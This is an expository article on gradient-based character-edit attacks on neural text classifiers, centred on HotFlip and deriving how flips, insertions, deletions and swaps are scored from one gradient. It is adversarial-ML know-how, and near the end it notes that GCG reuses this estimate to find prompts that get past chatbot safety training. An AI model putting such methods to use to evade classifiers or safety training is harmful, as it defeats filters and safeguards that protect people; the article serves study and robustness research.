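# Gradient-based character-edit attacks on neural text classifiers

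## The problem and what the attacker needs

A character-edit attack changes a few characters of a text so that a neural text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, puts the text in the wrong one. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses those changes using the derivatives of the classifier's loss. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method of that name with a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gave the category World a probability of 57%, but changing "mood" to "mooP" made it give Sci/Tech 95%. In a second item, about the British politician Gordon Brown, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the prediction from 75% World to 94% Business.

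Most readers would take either change for a typo. Both examples were chosen for display, and the first was easy to flip because the classifier was only 57% confident in its original label, so they show only that changing one letter can be enough to change the prediction.

### From characters to a loss

A character-level model takes a text as a sequence of characters from a fixed alphabet, V. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used 70 characters: the 26 letters, 10 digits, 33 other symbols and the new-line character. Each character becomes a one-hot vector with |V| entries, one per character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. The vector for c, the third character in that alphabet, has its 1 in the third entry. A text of L characters becomes a table with L rows and |V| columns.

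Many models then multiply each one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, whose columns are short learned vectors, one for each character. The multiplication selects the character's column, so software usually implements it as a lookup. Treating it as a multiplication is useful to the attacker because it gives derivatives with respect to the one-hot entries, which a lookup does not provide.

Further layers combine the character vectors into one score per category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct category, and the attacker looks for edits that increase it. For the Soweto item, whose correct category is World, the loss was 0.56 before the edit (−ln 0.57). The edit reduced the probability of World to at most 5%, which raised the loss to at least 3.0.

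A forward pass runs the text through the layers and computes the probabilities and the loss. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the input to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every number that went into it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the entries of the one-hot table. Each of these measures how steeply the loss would rise if that entry increased slightly.

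Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, an architecture that Kim, Jernite and colleagues designed to predict the next word of a sentence (*Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, 2015). The model builds a vector for each word from its characters. A convolution filter, a small matrix of weights, slides along the word's character vectors and produces a number at each position, and the model keeps only the largest. Each filter thus detects one short string of characters. A highway layer mixes the filter outputs with a transformed copy of them, and an LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the resulting word vectors in order. Ebrahimi and colleagues added a single dense layer after the last LSTM state to turn the model into a classifier. Their version had character vectors of 25 numbers, 1,000 filters six characters wide, and two LSTM layers of 500 units.

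Each of the model's 1,000 filters is six characters wide, longer than the word "mood", so changing one letter in that word alters the input of every filter. When Ebrahimi and colleagues inspected the word vectors after the highway layer, they found that "loral", an edited "local", lay closest to "moral" and "coral", and that "owered", from "lowered", lay closest to "powered". A word-level model would have mapped both misspellings to one "unknown" symbol. A character-level model computes a vector for any string, and Ebrahimi and colleagues think the resulting crowding of vectors makes such models more likely to misbehave under small edits. This explanation is plausible, but they show only eight words, all chosen because the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours.

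The texts came from AG's News, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from a web corpus of 496,835 articles. They kept the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech), with 30,000 training and 1,900 test texts in each. The attacked model, a CharCNN-LSTM, was competent for its time. It misclassified 8.27% of unedited test texts, compared with between 9.5% and 15.7% for Zhang and colleagues' own character-level networks and 7.64% for their best model, a linear classifier on weighted counts of short word sequences.

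### Why a small step does not give text

Gradient attacks began with images, where the gradient is easy to use. The fast gradient sign method adds or subtracts a tiny amount at every pixel, whichever raises the loss, and the result is still an image because pixel values can change slightly. But if the 1 in a row of the one-hot table drops to 0.98 and another entry rises to 0.02, the row no longer represents any character. The smallest valid change is a flip, which replaces one character with another at the same position by changing one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

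In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried the image method on a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, targeting a character-level network designed by Zhang and colleagues. The prediction changed from Means of Transportation to Company, but the altered text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". Stray letters had replaced the spaces, while nearly all the original letters remained. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues encoded a blank as a row of zeros, so even a minute increase makes some letter the largest entry in that row, while in the other rows the existing 1 is still the largest. Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients, which produced "dual purboce matorcycle", a legible phrase with easily noticed errors.

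So the attacker has to choose among many whole edits. A text of L = 200 characters with an alphabet of |V| = 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single flips, because each position admits 69 replacements. Exactly r flips can produce C(200, r) × 69^r different texts, where C(200, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of 200. The last column below assumes, for illustration, a machine that does a thousand forward passes per second.

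| Flips | Different texts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,800 | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 95 million | 26 hours |
| 3 | 430 billion | 14 years |
| 20 | about 10^64 | out of the question |

Insertions roughly double the number of single edits, since any of 70 characters can go into any of 201 gaps. Deletions add only 200. The alphabet may also be larger than 70 characters. Zhang and colleagues merged upper and lower case, but an attack that writes "mooP" needs the capitals as separate characters. Adding the 26 capitals raises the number of single flips to 19,000.

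Trying all 14,000 single flips is therefore feasible but wasteful, and trying every pair is impractical, at least for anyone who wants to test thousands of texts. One backward pass gives a first-order estimate of how much each single flip would change the loss, before any edited text is run through the model.

### What the attacker knows and may change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the usual terms for attackers. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the labels or confidences returned. Attackers in between are gray-box, and NIST's examples include one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. That attacker has everything a gradient-based character attack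 requires, namely the parameters, code that runs the model, the character encoding, and a correct label from which to compute the loss. Strictly by NIST's definitions, many such attacks are therefore gray-box. Papers on text attacks generally classify attackers only by whether they have access to the parameters, and by that usage HotFlip is white-box.

A query-based, or black-box, attack uses only the model's outputs. An attacker who sees a confidence score can tell whether an edit helped a little, while one who sees only the predicted label can't detect progress until that label changes. In both white-box and black-box attacks, the model is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker changes only the text.

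The budget r is the largest number of edits the attacker may make. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed up to 10% of a document's characters, which is 20 edits in a 200-character text. If an attack only flips characters, one can count its edits by counting the positions where the old and new texts differ. This doesn't work for insertions and deletions, because they shift everything after the edit. "Lowered" and "owered" differ at all seven positions, though a single deletion separates them. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so here it is 1. However, it counts swapping two neighbouring letters, one of the most common typing errors, as two edits.

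Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify within its budget. Some papers instead report the fall in accuracy, which is easy to confuse with success rate. If a model is right on 91.7% of texts and an attack succeeds on 90% of those, accuracy falls to about 9%, a drop of about 83 percentage points. Neither figure means much without the budget, because an attacker who may rewrite the whole text will nearly always succeed.

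Outsiders usually do not have access to a classifier's gradients. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, called the black-box setting the more realistic one, and NIST likewise rates black-box attacks the most practical. The owner of a commercial mail filter has its parameters, while a spammer does not. The owner is also the person most likely to run a white-box test, because white-box analysis, according to NIST, serves mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Testing with queries alone gives the owner less information, and its only benefit is realism about one kind of attacker.

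If a classifier's weights are public, anyone can download it and compute its gradients. An attacker who knows that a service runs it unmodified can then prepare the edits offline. Adversarial texts made for one model sometimes fool another, so a secret model can also be vulnerable. Liang and colleagues suggested training a substitute model and attacking that.

### Text attacks before HotFlip

Spammers were editing text to evade classifiers long before spam filters used neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers added harmless words to their mail and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game in which the attacker knows everything about a naive Bayes spam filter and looks for the set of changes that gets a message through with the least effort. In such a filter, each feature adds a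 fixed amount to the log-odds of spam, whatever the other features are, so the attacker can calculate the effect of each change separately. Finding the best combination of changes is still NP-hard in general, though dynamic programming approximates it well. In a neural network, the attacker can't calculate these effects separately, because the effect of changing one letter depends on all the others.

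Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely know the filter, and worked out what an attacker could do with queries alone. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let a simulated spammer change words and see whether the message got through. More than half the time, the spammer ended within 17% of the lowest possible number of changes. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against a maximum-entropy filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, these medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. They exclude the runs in which the spammer never got started, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

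Neural models can fail on typos even when no attacker chooses them. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added random typos to texts and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On German to English, the Nematus system's score fell from 34.2 to 3.4 when they swapped two inner letters in every word of four letters or more, and to 0.6 when they replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. Misspellings collected from real writers lowered it to 10.7. The synthetic typos affected nearly every word, so the experiment doesn't show how few well-chosen edits would be enough.

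Liang and colleagues had already used gradients to choose where to edit a text and which phrases to borrow from other categories, but a person made the edits, which took about 15 minutes per text. To find the phrases, they took the 50 characters with the largest derivatives in each text, marked words that contained at least three of them, and joined adjacent marked words into "hot phrases". The gradient gave little advantage in this step. A query-only variant, which blanked out one word at a time and recorded the change in confidence, found about 80% of the same phrases. On the largest dataset, it took 107 hours, compared with 116 for the gradient method.

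One of their edits comes very close to HotFlip. They replaced "film" with "flim", which they took from a list of common misspellings, and the prediction went from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company. They then checked the derivatives for the four one-hot entries that the typo changes, and all four had the right sign. But the derivatives add up to a predicted rise in the loss of about 0.07, while the actual rise was at least 4.6 if the cost was the usual log-loss. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2018, computes this kind of prediction for every possible flip and picks the flip with the largest, so it needs no list of misspellings or human editor.

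## Scoring one edit from a single gradient

Some flips raise the loss far more than others. Ebrahimi's (2018) doctoral dissertation, which includes the HotFlip work, compares two edits of the Soweto headline. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changes the predicted class to Sci/Tech and raises the loss by at least 2.4. Changing "township" to "townshiq" only lowers the probability of World from 57% to 52% and raises the loss by 0.09. A single gradient, computed on the unedited headline, gives a score for every flip, including these two.

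### The score of a flip

Call the one-hot table x, and let x(i, c) be its entry for character c at position i. The backward pass produces a second table of the same shape, whose entry g(i, c) is the derivative of the loss J with respect to x(i, c). If v is a change to the table, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after the change:

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + Σ g(i, c) · v(i, c)

The sum runs over every position and character, but for a flip nearly all of v is zero. Replacing a with b at position i gives v a −1 at a and a +1 at b. Only two terms of the sum remain, and they are the flip's estimated gain:

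gain(i, a → b) = g(i, b) − g(i, a)

Ebrahimi and colleagues call this the directional derivative of the loss along v. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the derivative is −0.4 for d, 0.5 for P and 0.1 for t. Changing d to P then has an estimated gain of 0.9, and changing it to t has an estimated gain of 0.5. Every replacement at one position subtracts the same derivative, that of the current character, so the best replacement is the character with the largest derivative.

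Comparing positions requires subtracting the current character's derivative from the replacement's. If another position has a derivative of 1.0 for its best replacement and 0.9 for its current character, flipping it gains only 0.1. An attacker who skips the subtraction will wrongly choose this position because 1.0 is the largest number in the table.

The attack has to exclude some flips whatever their score, such as those that put a padding symbol in the middle of a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues also exclude any change that produces a word in the model's vocabulary, because it is more likely to alter the meaning.

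### Scoring every flip at once

Because software implements the embedding as a lookup, computing the table g takes one more multiplication after the backward pass.

Let E(c) be the column of the embedding matrix that belongs to character c. The vector at position i is then e(i) = Σ x(i, c) · E(c), summed over the alphabet. Now raise the entry x(i, c) by a tiny amount ε. The vector e(i) moves by ε · E(c). If h(i) is the gradient of the loss at e(i), the loss moves by ε times the dot product of E(c) and h(i). Therefore:

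g(i, c) = E(c) · h(i)

gain(i, a → b) = (E(b) − E(a)) · h(i)

The one-hot gradient at a position is the transposed embedding matrix times the gradient at the embedding. A flip from character a to character b scores well if the loss rises in the direction from a's vector to b's. Among vectors in that direction, a more distant one gets a higher score.

The extra multiplication adds little computation. It takes 200 × 96 × 25 = 480,000 multiplications for a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96 and the 25-number vectors of the HotFlip classifier. For the same text, the classifier's 1,000 convolution filters, each covering six characters, need about 30 million multiplications in a single forward pass, and they are only one layer. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the number of passes doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet. This is helpful with 96 characters and almost essential when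 the attack chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

Attacks on words and word pieces use the same formula. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for short phrases that mislead a model on any input. For each position in the phrase, the search averages the gradient over a batch of texts and computes one dot product per vocabulary entry. It then picks the replacement that most lowers the loss for the attacker's target category. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) derives the score for replacing words in a translation system and notes that the formula also works for character-based models.

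The attacker needs the gradient at the output of the embedding lookup, which is separate for each position. It is easy to mistakenly use the gradient that training code stores for the embedding matrix. That gradient adds together all positions where a character occurs, so the two o's in "mood" share a single number per coordinate.

The HotFlip attack in AllenNLP, an open-source language-processing library, replaces whole words rather than individual characters. If the model builds word vectors from characters, the software embeds up to 5,000 vocabulary words and uses the results as an embedding matrix. According to the documentation, this can be a problem for models that have only a character vocabulary. The software also chooses the position first, by the length of the gradient vector, then looks for the best replacement there. This can miss the best flip, because the position with the longest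 gradient may have no available replacement in that gradient's direction.

### A case small enough to check

For example, suppose a classifier has two categories and a single score s, where a positive s favours the correct category. The loss is J = log(1 + e^−s). At s = 2, the model gives the correct category a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.127. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + e^s), which is −0.119 at this score.

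Suppose a flip lowers s by 3. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.119 × 3 = 0.358. But the new score is −1, where the loss is 1.313, so the true rise is 1.186, more than three times the estimate. The probability of the correct category falls to 27%, and the classifier mislabels the text.

The estimate is too small because the loss curve bends upwards. Near s = 2 the curve is almost flat, since the model is already fairly sure of itself, and it gets steeper as s falls. The gradient measures only the slope at the starting point. Other flips on the same text give the same pattern:

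| Fall in s | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 1.186 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 2.000 |

Every estimate is too low, but the estimates rank the flips correctly. This always happens if s is a sum of separate terms, one for each character. In such a model, the gradient gives the exact change in s from each flip, and a larger fall in s always means a larger rise in loss. In a real network, the effect of one character depends on its neighbours, so the estimates can also rank flips incorrectly.

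So the estimate is useful for ranking flips but is a poor predictor of whether any of them will succeed. The estimated and true gains differ most when the model is confident. At s = 10, a flip that lowers s by 12 has an estimated gain of 0.0005 and a true gain of 2.1.

This probably explains most of the mismatch in the "flim" example, where Liang and colleagues' derivatives predicted a rise of about 0.07 and the loss actually rose by at least 4.6. The model gave the correct category 99.6%, so the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds (s in the toy case) was only 0.004, assuming again that the cost was the usual log-loss. Dividing 0.07 by 0.004 gives a predicted fall in the log-odds of roughly 17. The actual fall was at least 10, from 5.5 to −4.6 or lower, so the prediction was about the right size in terms of the log-odds.

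An attacker can avoid the flat part of the curve by differentiating s instead of J. For a given text, this multiplies all scores by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same unless the model is so confident that the computer rounds the probability to 1. The gradient of J may then be exactly zero, which gives every flip the same score. Ebrahimi recounts how Carlini and Wagner computed gradients from the category scores before the softmax to break an image-classifier defence that depended on this kind of overconfidence.

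### Insertions and deletions as rows of flips

An insertion changes the length of the text, and the gradient has no entry for a position that doesn't exist yet. Ebrahimi and colleagues get around this with padding. Their model gives every word a row of n slots, where n is the largest number of characters it allows in a word, and fills the unused slots with a padding symbol. With n = 6, "cat" occupies the slots like this, with an underscore for padding:

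| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | c | a | t | _ | _ | _ |
| After inserting h | c | h | a | t | _ | _ |

Slot by slot, the insertion consists of three flips: a becomes h, t becomes a, and padding becomes t. Its vector v is the sum of the three flip vectors, so its estimated gain is the sum of their gains. In general, to insert b at slot j of a word, where the character a now stands, the attacker computes

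gain = [g(j, b) − g(j, a)] + Σ [g(k, character now in slot k−1) − g(k, character now in slot k)]

with k running from j+1 to n. In the bracket before the sum is the flip that brings in the new letter. The sum accounts for the shift, in which every later slot takes over the character of its left-hand neighbour.

Suppose the three flips in "cat" have gains of 0.30, −0.05 and 0.20. The estimated gain of inserting h is then 0.45.

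Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that the word has at most n − 1 characters, so an insertion can shift the last letter into a padding slot. Slots beyond the word's new end stay padding and contribute nothing to the score. A slot also contributes nothing when the letter shifted into it matches the one already there. For example, inserting a letter at the front of "mood" moves the first o into the second o's slot, so that slot doesn't change.

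A deletion shifts the characters to the left. To delete the character at slot j, the attacker adds up, for k from j to n,

g(k, character now in slot k+1) − g(k, character now in slot k)

where padding moves into the last slot. Deleting h from "chat" turns h into a, a into t, and t into padding. These are the flips of the "cat" example in reverse, but their gains aren't simply the old ones with the sign changed, because the gradient now comes from "chat". A deletion involves no choice of letter, so a word of four letters has four possible deletions. With an alphabet of 96, it has 380 flips.

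Inserting or deleting a character at the end of a word takes only one flip. Changing a padding symbol to "s" turns "cat" into "cats", and changing the "s" back to padding reverses the edit.

### Swaps

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, added the exchange of two adjacent characters. A swap changes exactly two slots and shifts nothing. If a is at slot j and b at slot j+1, its gain is

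[g(j, b) − g(j, a)] + [g(j+1, a) − g(j+1, b)]

These are the same four derivatives that Liang and colleagues checked for "film" and "flim". Swapping two equal letters has no effect, and a word of w letters has at most w − 1 swaps. The attack counts a swap as one operation, although edit distance counts it as two, so comparing budgets across papers requires knowing which count each paper used.

### What the scoring costs

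Scoring a flip takes one subtraction, while scoring an insertion or deletion takes up to n, one for each slot from the edit to the end of the row. Computing every sum from scratch can therefore take up to n times as long as scoring the flips. The number of forward and backward passes doesn't change, since all the sums use the same gradient table.

The attacker can avoid most of this extra work by starting at the end of the word and keeping a running total of the shift terms. This works because the shift part of the insertion formula doesn't depend on which letter the attacker inserts, and the term for a given slot is the same for every insertion further to the left. In "cat", the total for everything to the right of slot 2 is −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15. The score for inserting any letter at slot 2 is the score for flipping the a to that letter, plus 0.15.

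The shortcut also shows that, before any normalization, the letter that scores best as an insertion at a slot is always the one that scores best as a flip there. This is odd because the two edits produce quite different strings. In "cat", flipping the "a" to "h" gives "cht", which loses the vowel, while inserting "h" before the "a" gives "chat", which keeps it. There is no obvious reason why the same letter should always do the most damage in both cases.

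When a classifier splits text into words, an insertion shifts only the rest of its own word, so its score is a short sum. Ebrahimi notes that the character-level network of Zhang and colleagues treats the text as one long sequence of characters, without splitting it into words. In that network, an insertion at the start of a 200-character text shifts all 200 characters, so its score is a sum of about 200 terms.

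The formulas above cover only edits inside a word. Inserting a space splits a word and moves every later word down a row in the word grid, while deleting a space joins two words and moves the later ones up. Writing either edit as flips would mean adding terms for every later word.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

A sum of several gains can be larger than a single gain merely because it has more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide an operation's vector v by its L2 length, √(2N), where N is the number of flips. Each flip puts one −1 and one +1 into v, so the squares of the entries add up to 2N. After the division, every vector has length 1, and the score measures how much the loss rises per unit of distance. One could also divide by the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is 2N.

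The choice can change which edit ranks first. Suppose the best flip elsewhere in the text has a gain of 0.28. To rank first, the insertion in "cat" must score higher than both that flip and the flip from "cat" to "cht", which is the first term in the insertion's own score.

| Edit | N | Sum of gains | Divided by √(2N) | Divided by 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" to "chat" | 3 | 0.45 | 0.184 | 0.075 |
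| "cat" to "cht" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| Flip elsewhere | 1 | 0.28 | 0.198 | 0.140 |

Without division, the insertion scores highest by a wide margin. Dividing by √6 reduces its score from 0.45 to 0.184, while dividing by √2 reduces the other flip's score from 0.28 to 0.198, so the insertion drops from first place to last.

Dividing the sum may not be right. The Taylor expansion uses the undivided sum to predict the change in loss from the whole step, and the budget counts an insertion as one edit however many slots it changes. If the estimates were accurate, an attacker choosing between "chat" and "cht", which each count as one edit, should choose the one with the estimate of 0.45.

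The best argument for dividing by √(2N) is that the estimates are inaccurate. If each flip in the sum has an independent error of similar size, the error of the total grows with √N. An attacker who picks the highest of thousands of scores will then tend to pick long sums whose errors happen to be positive. Dividing puts all the errors on the same scale. As a side effect, it favours edits near the ends of words, where N is small.

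The choice seems to matter little in practice. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou normalized the operations by both the L1 and the L2 length and found that this "had little impact". They give no figures, and the finding comes from translation, but Ebrahimi repeats it in the dissertation's chapter on text classification. The example above was built so that the scores would be close. On a real text, the leading flip may often be far enough ahead that normalizing doesn't change the result.

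Keeping only the sign of each gradient coordinate may help more. This normalization removes differences in gradient size between positions, and it can change the ranking of flips as well as insertions. It improved the word-replacement attacks in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, but whether it would help with characters is an open question.

### Is an insertion really a row of flips?

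The insertion formula describes the one-hot table exactly, but adding up the gains is doubtful because a convolutional network is designed to respond in the same way to a string wherever it occurs. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared estimated with true changes in loss only for flips, so any judgment of the estimate for insertions has to rest mainly on an analysis of the architecture.

If the score s is a sum of separate terms, one per slot, adding the gains is correct and the predicted change in s is exact. This is not generally true for a filter followed by a maximum. For example, suppose a model has a single filter, two characters wide, that detects "at". The filter adds 1 if the first character in its window is a and 1 if the second is t, and s is the largest value over all positions. For "cat", s is 2, from slots 2 and 3.

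Inserting h gives "chat", which still contains "at" one slot further to the right, so s stays at 2 and the loss doesn't change. But the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.119 × 2 = 0.238, because the gradient passes only through slots 2 and 3, the window that produced the maximum. Slot 2 changes from a to h and slot 3 from t to a, and each change lowers the predicted s by 1. The formula doesn't account for the filter matching "at" in slots 3 and 4 instead.

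The flip from "cat" to "cht" does lower s from 2 to 1, as the formula predicts. The flip's estimated rise in loss is 0.119, and its true rise is 0.186. So an attacker who ranks edits by the undivided scores will choose a useless insertion over a flip that works. Dividing by √(2N) doesn't fix this, because the insertion still scores higher, 0.097 to 0.084. Dividing by 2N does put the flip ahead, 0.060 to 0.040.

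This is an extreme case, built to make the formula fail. The filters in the HotFlip classifier are six characters wide, so an insertion in the middle of a short word changes most of the windows that contain any letters. The windows most likely to stay unchanged begin after the insertion and cover the end of the word. Some of Ebrahimi's examples fit this, at least for deletions. The nearest neighbours of "owered" include "powered", "empowered" and "overpowered", which all share its ending. Ebrahimi describes deletions as more benign because they often preserve information such as a word's prefix or tense.

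A theorem supports the argument for one family of networks. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, studied convolutional classifiers that add up the outputs of the last convolutional layer over all positions. They measured the margin, the difference between the scores of two categories, and proved that

|margin(P) − margin(Q)| ≤ C × (edit distance between P and Q)

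for any two texts P and Q. The constant C depends on the model's weights but not on the length of the text or the place of the edit. One insertion at the start of a 200-character text can therefore change the margin by at most C, the same limit as for one flip. Anyone who treated the insertion as 200 separate flips would get a limit of 200 × C. The proof avoids this by comparing the two texts with a distance that allows gaps, so that shifted characters line up with their old selves.

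The theorem doesn't cover the HotFlip classifier, which takes a maximum over positions and then applies an LSTM. It also gives only an upper limit, and the true effect of either edit may be much smaller. But it shows that, in the networks it covers, the number of characters an insertion shifts is a poor guide to how large an effect the insertion can have.

### What the experiments suggest

Ebrahimi compared flips, insertions and deletions on AG's News, using sentences of up to 25 words. Flips caused the classifier to mislabel 99.4% of the sentences it had classified correctly, with 3.6 changes on average. Insertions worked on 82.9% with 4.0 changes, and deletions on 79.3% with 4.7. Deletions may have done worse because they offer few candidates, but insertions offer about as many as flips. The experiment can't show whether insertions do less harm to this classifier or their scores are worse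 at identifying the harmful ones.

A comparison with random edits says more about the scores themselves. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou changed every word of the source text once, choosing the edit either by its gradient score or at random, and measured the BLEU score of the resulting English translations. A lower BLEU score means more damage. The table gives the number of additional BLEU points that the gradient-chosen edits removed, compared with random edits of the same type:

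| Source language | Flip | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| German | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Czech | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The gradient helped most with flips in all three languages. For German and Czech, swaps chosen by gradient did slightly less damage than random ones. These results are consistent with the estimate working best for an edit that changes a single slot, but they are weak evidence. Random edits had already cut BLEU scores from roughly 26–38 on unedited text to 4–7, so edits chosen by gradient could not lower them much further. For French and German, random flips also did the least damage of the random edits, which left the gradient more room to improve on them.

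An attack's mix of operations is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Ebrahimi let the attack use any operation, it used mostly flips against the classifier and mostly insertions against a German-to-English translation system. The translation models had much larger one-hot gradients, and Ebrahimi infers that the shift terms contribute a large part of an insertion's estimated gain. The attacker controls only the first flip in an insertion, and the word's spelling determines the rest. If some of those terms are false alarms like the one in "chat", the preference for insertions may come more from the formula than from the model's weaknesses.

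### Making room first

There is a way to score insertions without any shift terms, which is to shift the text before computing the gradient. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, do this for BERT, working on pieces of words instead of characters. While fine-tuning the model they insert a special blank token at random places and leave the correct label as it is, so the model learns to ignore the blank. To score an insertion, the attacker puts a blank in the gap, computes the gradient there, and treats the insertion as a flip from the blank to the new token:

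gain = (E(new token) − E(blank)) · h(blank)

The model computes this gradient after everything to the right of the gap has moved, so there is no shift left to estimate. Each gap needs its own forward and backward pass, but these can run in parallel.

Guo and colleagues also use the blank to score deletions. They compute (E(token) − E(blank)) · h(token) and delete the token with the highest value. By the Taylor expansion, replacing a token with the blank changes the loss by the negative of that value, so the rule as printed deletes the token whose removal should lower the loss most. But they present the value as a measure of the token's importance, so the printed sign may be an error that an implementer would need to correct.

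An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model to recognise a blank, but any existing character can hold the place of the inserted one. For example, the attacker can duplicate a letter, turning "cat" into "caat". A forward pass then gives the true loss with the duplicate in place, and a backward pass lets the attacker score every other letter in that slot as an ordinary flip. A 200-character text has 201 gaps, so covering them all takes 201 forward passes and 201 backward passes. Trying every insertion would take about 19,300 forward passes, while the HotFlip formula needs only one forward and one backward pass.

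## Choosing several edits when each score is an estimate

A first-order estimate is reliable for small steps, but every flip is a large step. Two texts that differ by one flip are √2 apart in the one-hot table, so the attacker is using the gradient at one text to predict the loss at a distant one.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

In the toy classifier above, the estimates were too small but ranked the flips correctly, because the score s was a sum of separate terms. Most networks also contain units that switch on and off. The best known is the ReLU, relu(u) = max(0, u), which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Suppose that

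s = 2 − 3 × relu(u)

and that u is −0.5 for the original text. Flip A raises u to 0.5. The unit is off at the start, so its slope is zero, and so is A's estimated gain. In fact the flip switches the unit on, s falls from 2 to 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.347. Flip B acts on another part of the network and lowers s by 1. Its estimated gain is 0.119 and its true gain is 0.186. An attacker who follows the estimates chooses B, which does about half as much damage as A.

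The slope can also overestimate an edit's effect. Suppose s includes a term 3 × relu(w) with w = 0.1, and the constant is adjusted so that s is still 2. Flip C lowers w by 1. Based on the slope, s should fall by 3, but relu(w) is 0 once w has fallen by 0.1, so s falls by only 0.3.

| Flip | Predicted fall in s | True fall in s | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.347 |
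| B | 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.186 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0.358 | 0.041 |

The estimates rank the flips in the reverse of their true order. The HotFlip classifier's maximum over positions can also cause both errors. A window whose response is just below the largest gets no gradient, and a window whose response is only just the largest stops affecting the output once that response drops slightly.

Overestimates like C's probably hurt the attack more than underestimates do. An attacker who takes the highest of 14,000 scores will pick overestimated flips disproportionately often, and each one uses up part of the budget. If the attacker misses a flip because its score was underestimated, another flip may work instead.

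### How well the estimates rank real edits

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tested the estimate on their German-to-English translation system. In each test sentence, they chose the flip with the highest estimate for each word and applied all these flips at the same time. They compared the true increase in the sentence's loss with the sum of the estimates. Over about 1,100 sentences, the Spearman correlation was 0.61. This measure compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The estimates were less spread out than the true increases, which the researchers attribute to the linear approximation.

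They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits, but the test supports this only indirectly. The model is a translator, whose loss is a sum over all the words of the output, while a classifier makes one decision per text. Each data point is also a whole sentence, so the correlation measures whether the sentences with the most predicted damage are damaged the most, but an attacker needs to know which flip does the most damage within one sentence. Longer sentences have more flips and more output words, which increases both the predicted and the actual total damage and could produce some correlation by itself. On the other hand, applying all the flips together creates interactions that the estimates leave out, so the correlation for single flips might be higher.

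A later experiment did compare edits to the same text, though with subword tokens and a different goal. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for short prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. One method they examined, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses HotFlip's estimate to choose replacement tokens. People mostly use GCG to find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues revisited earlier searches, drew new replacements from the 1,024 with the best estimates, and ran the model on each.

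The replacements that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks. But the improvements near the top were larger, so the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

Cardoso and colleagues also tried replacements drawn without the gradient. Among tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, those with good estimates were more often improvements. But when they drew from the model's own predictions, many improvements had poor estimates, and those at the bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. So in this setting the estimate works as a coarse filter but is little help in choosing the best of the tokens that pass it.

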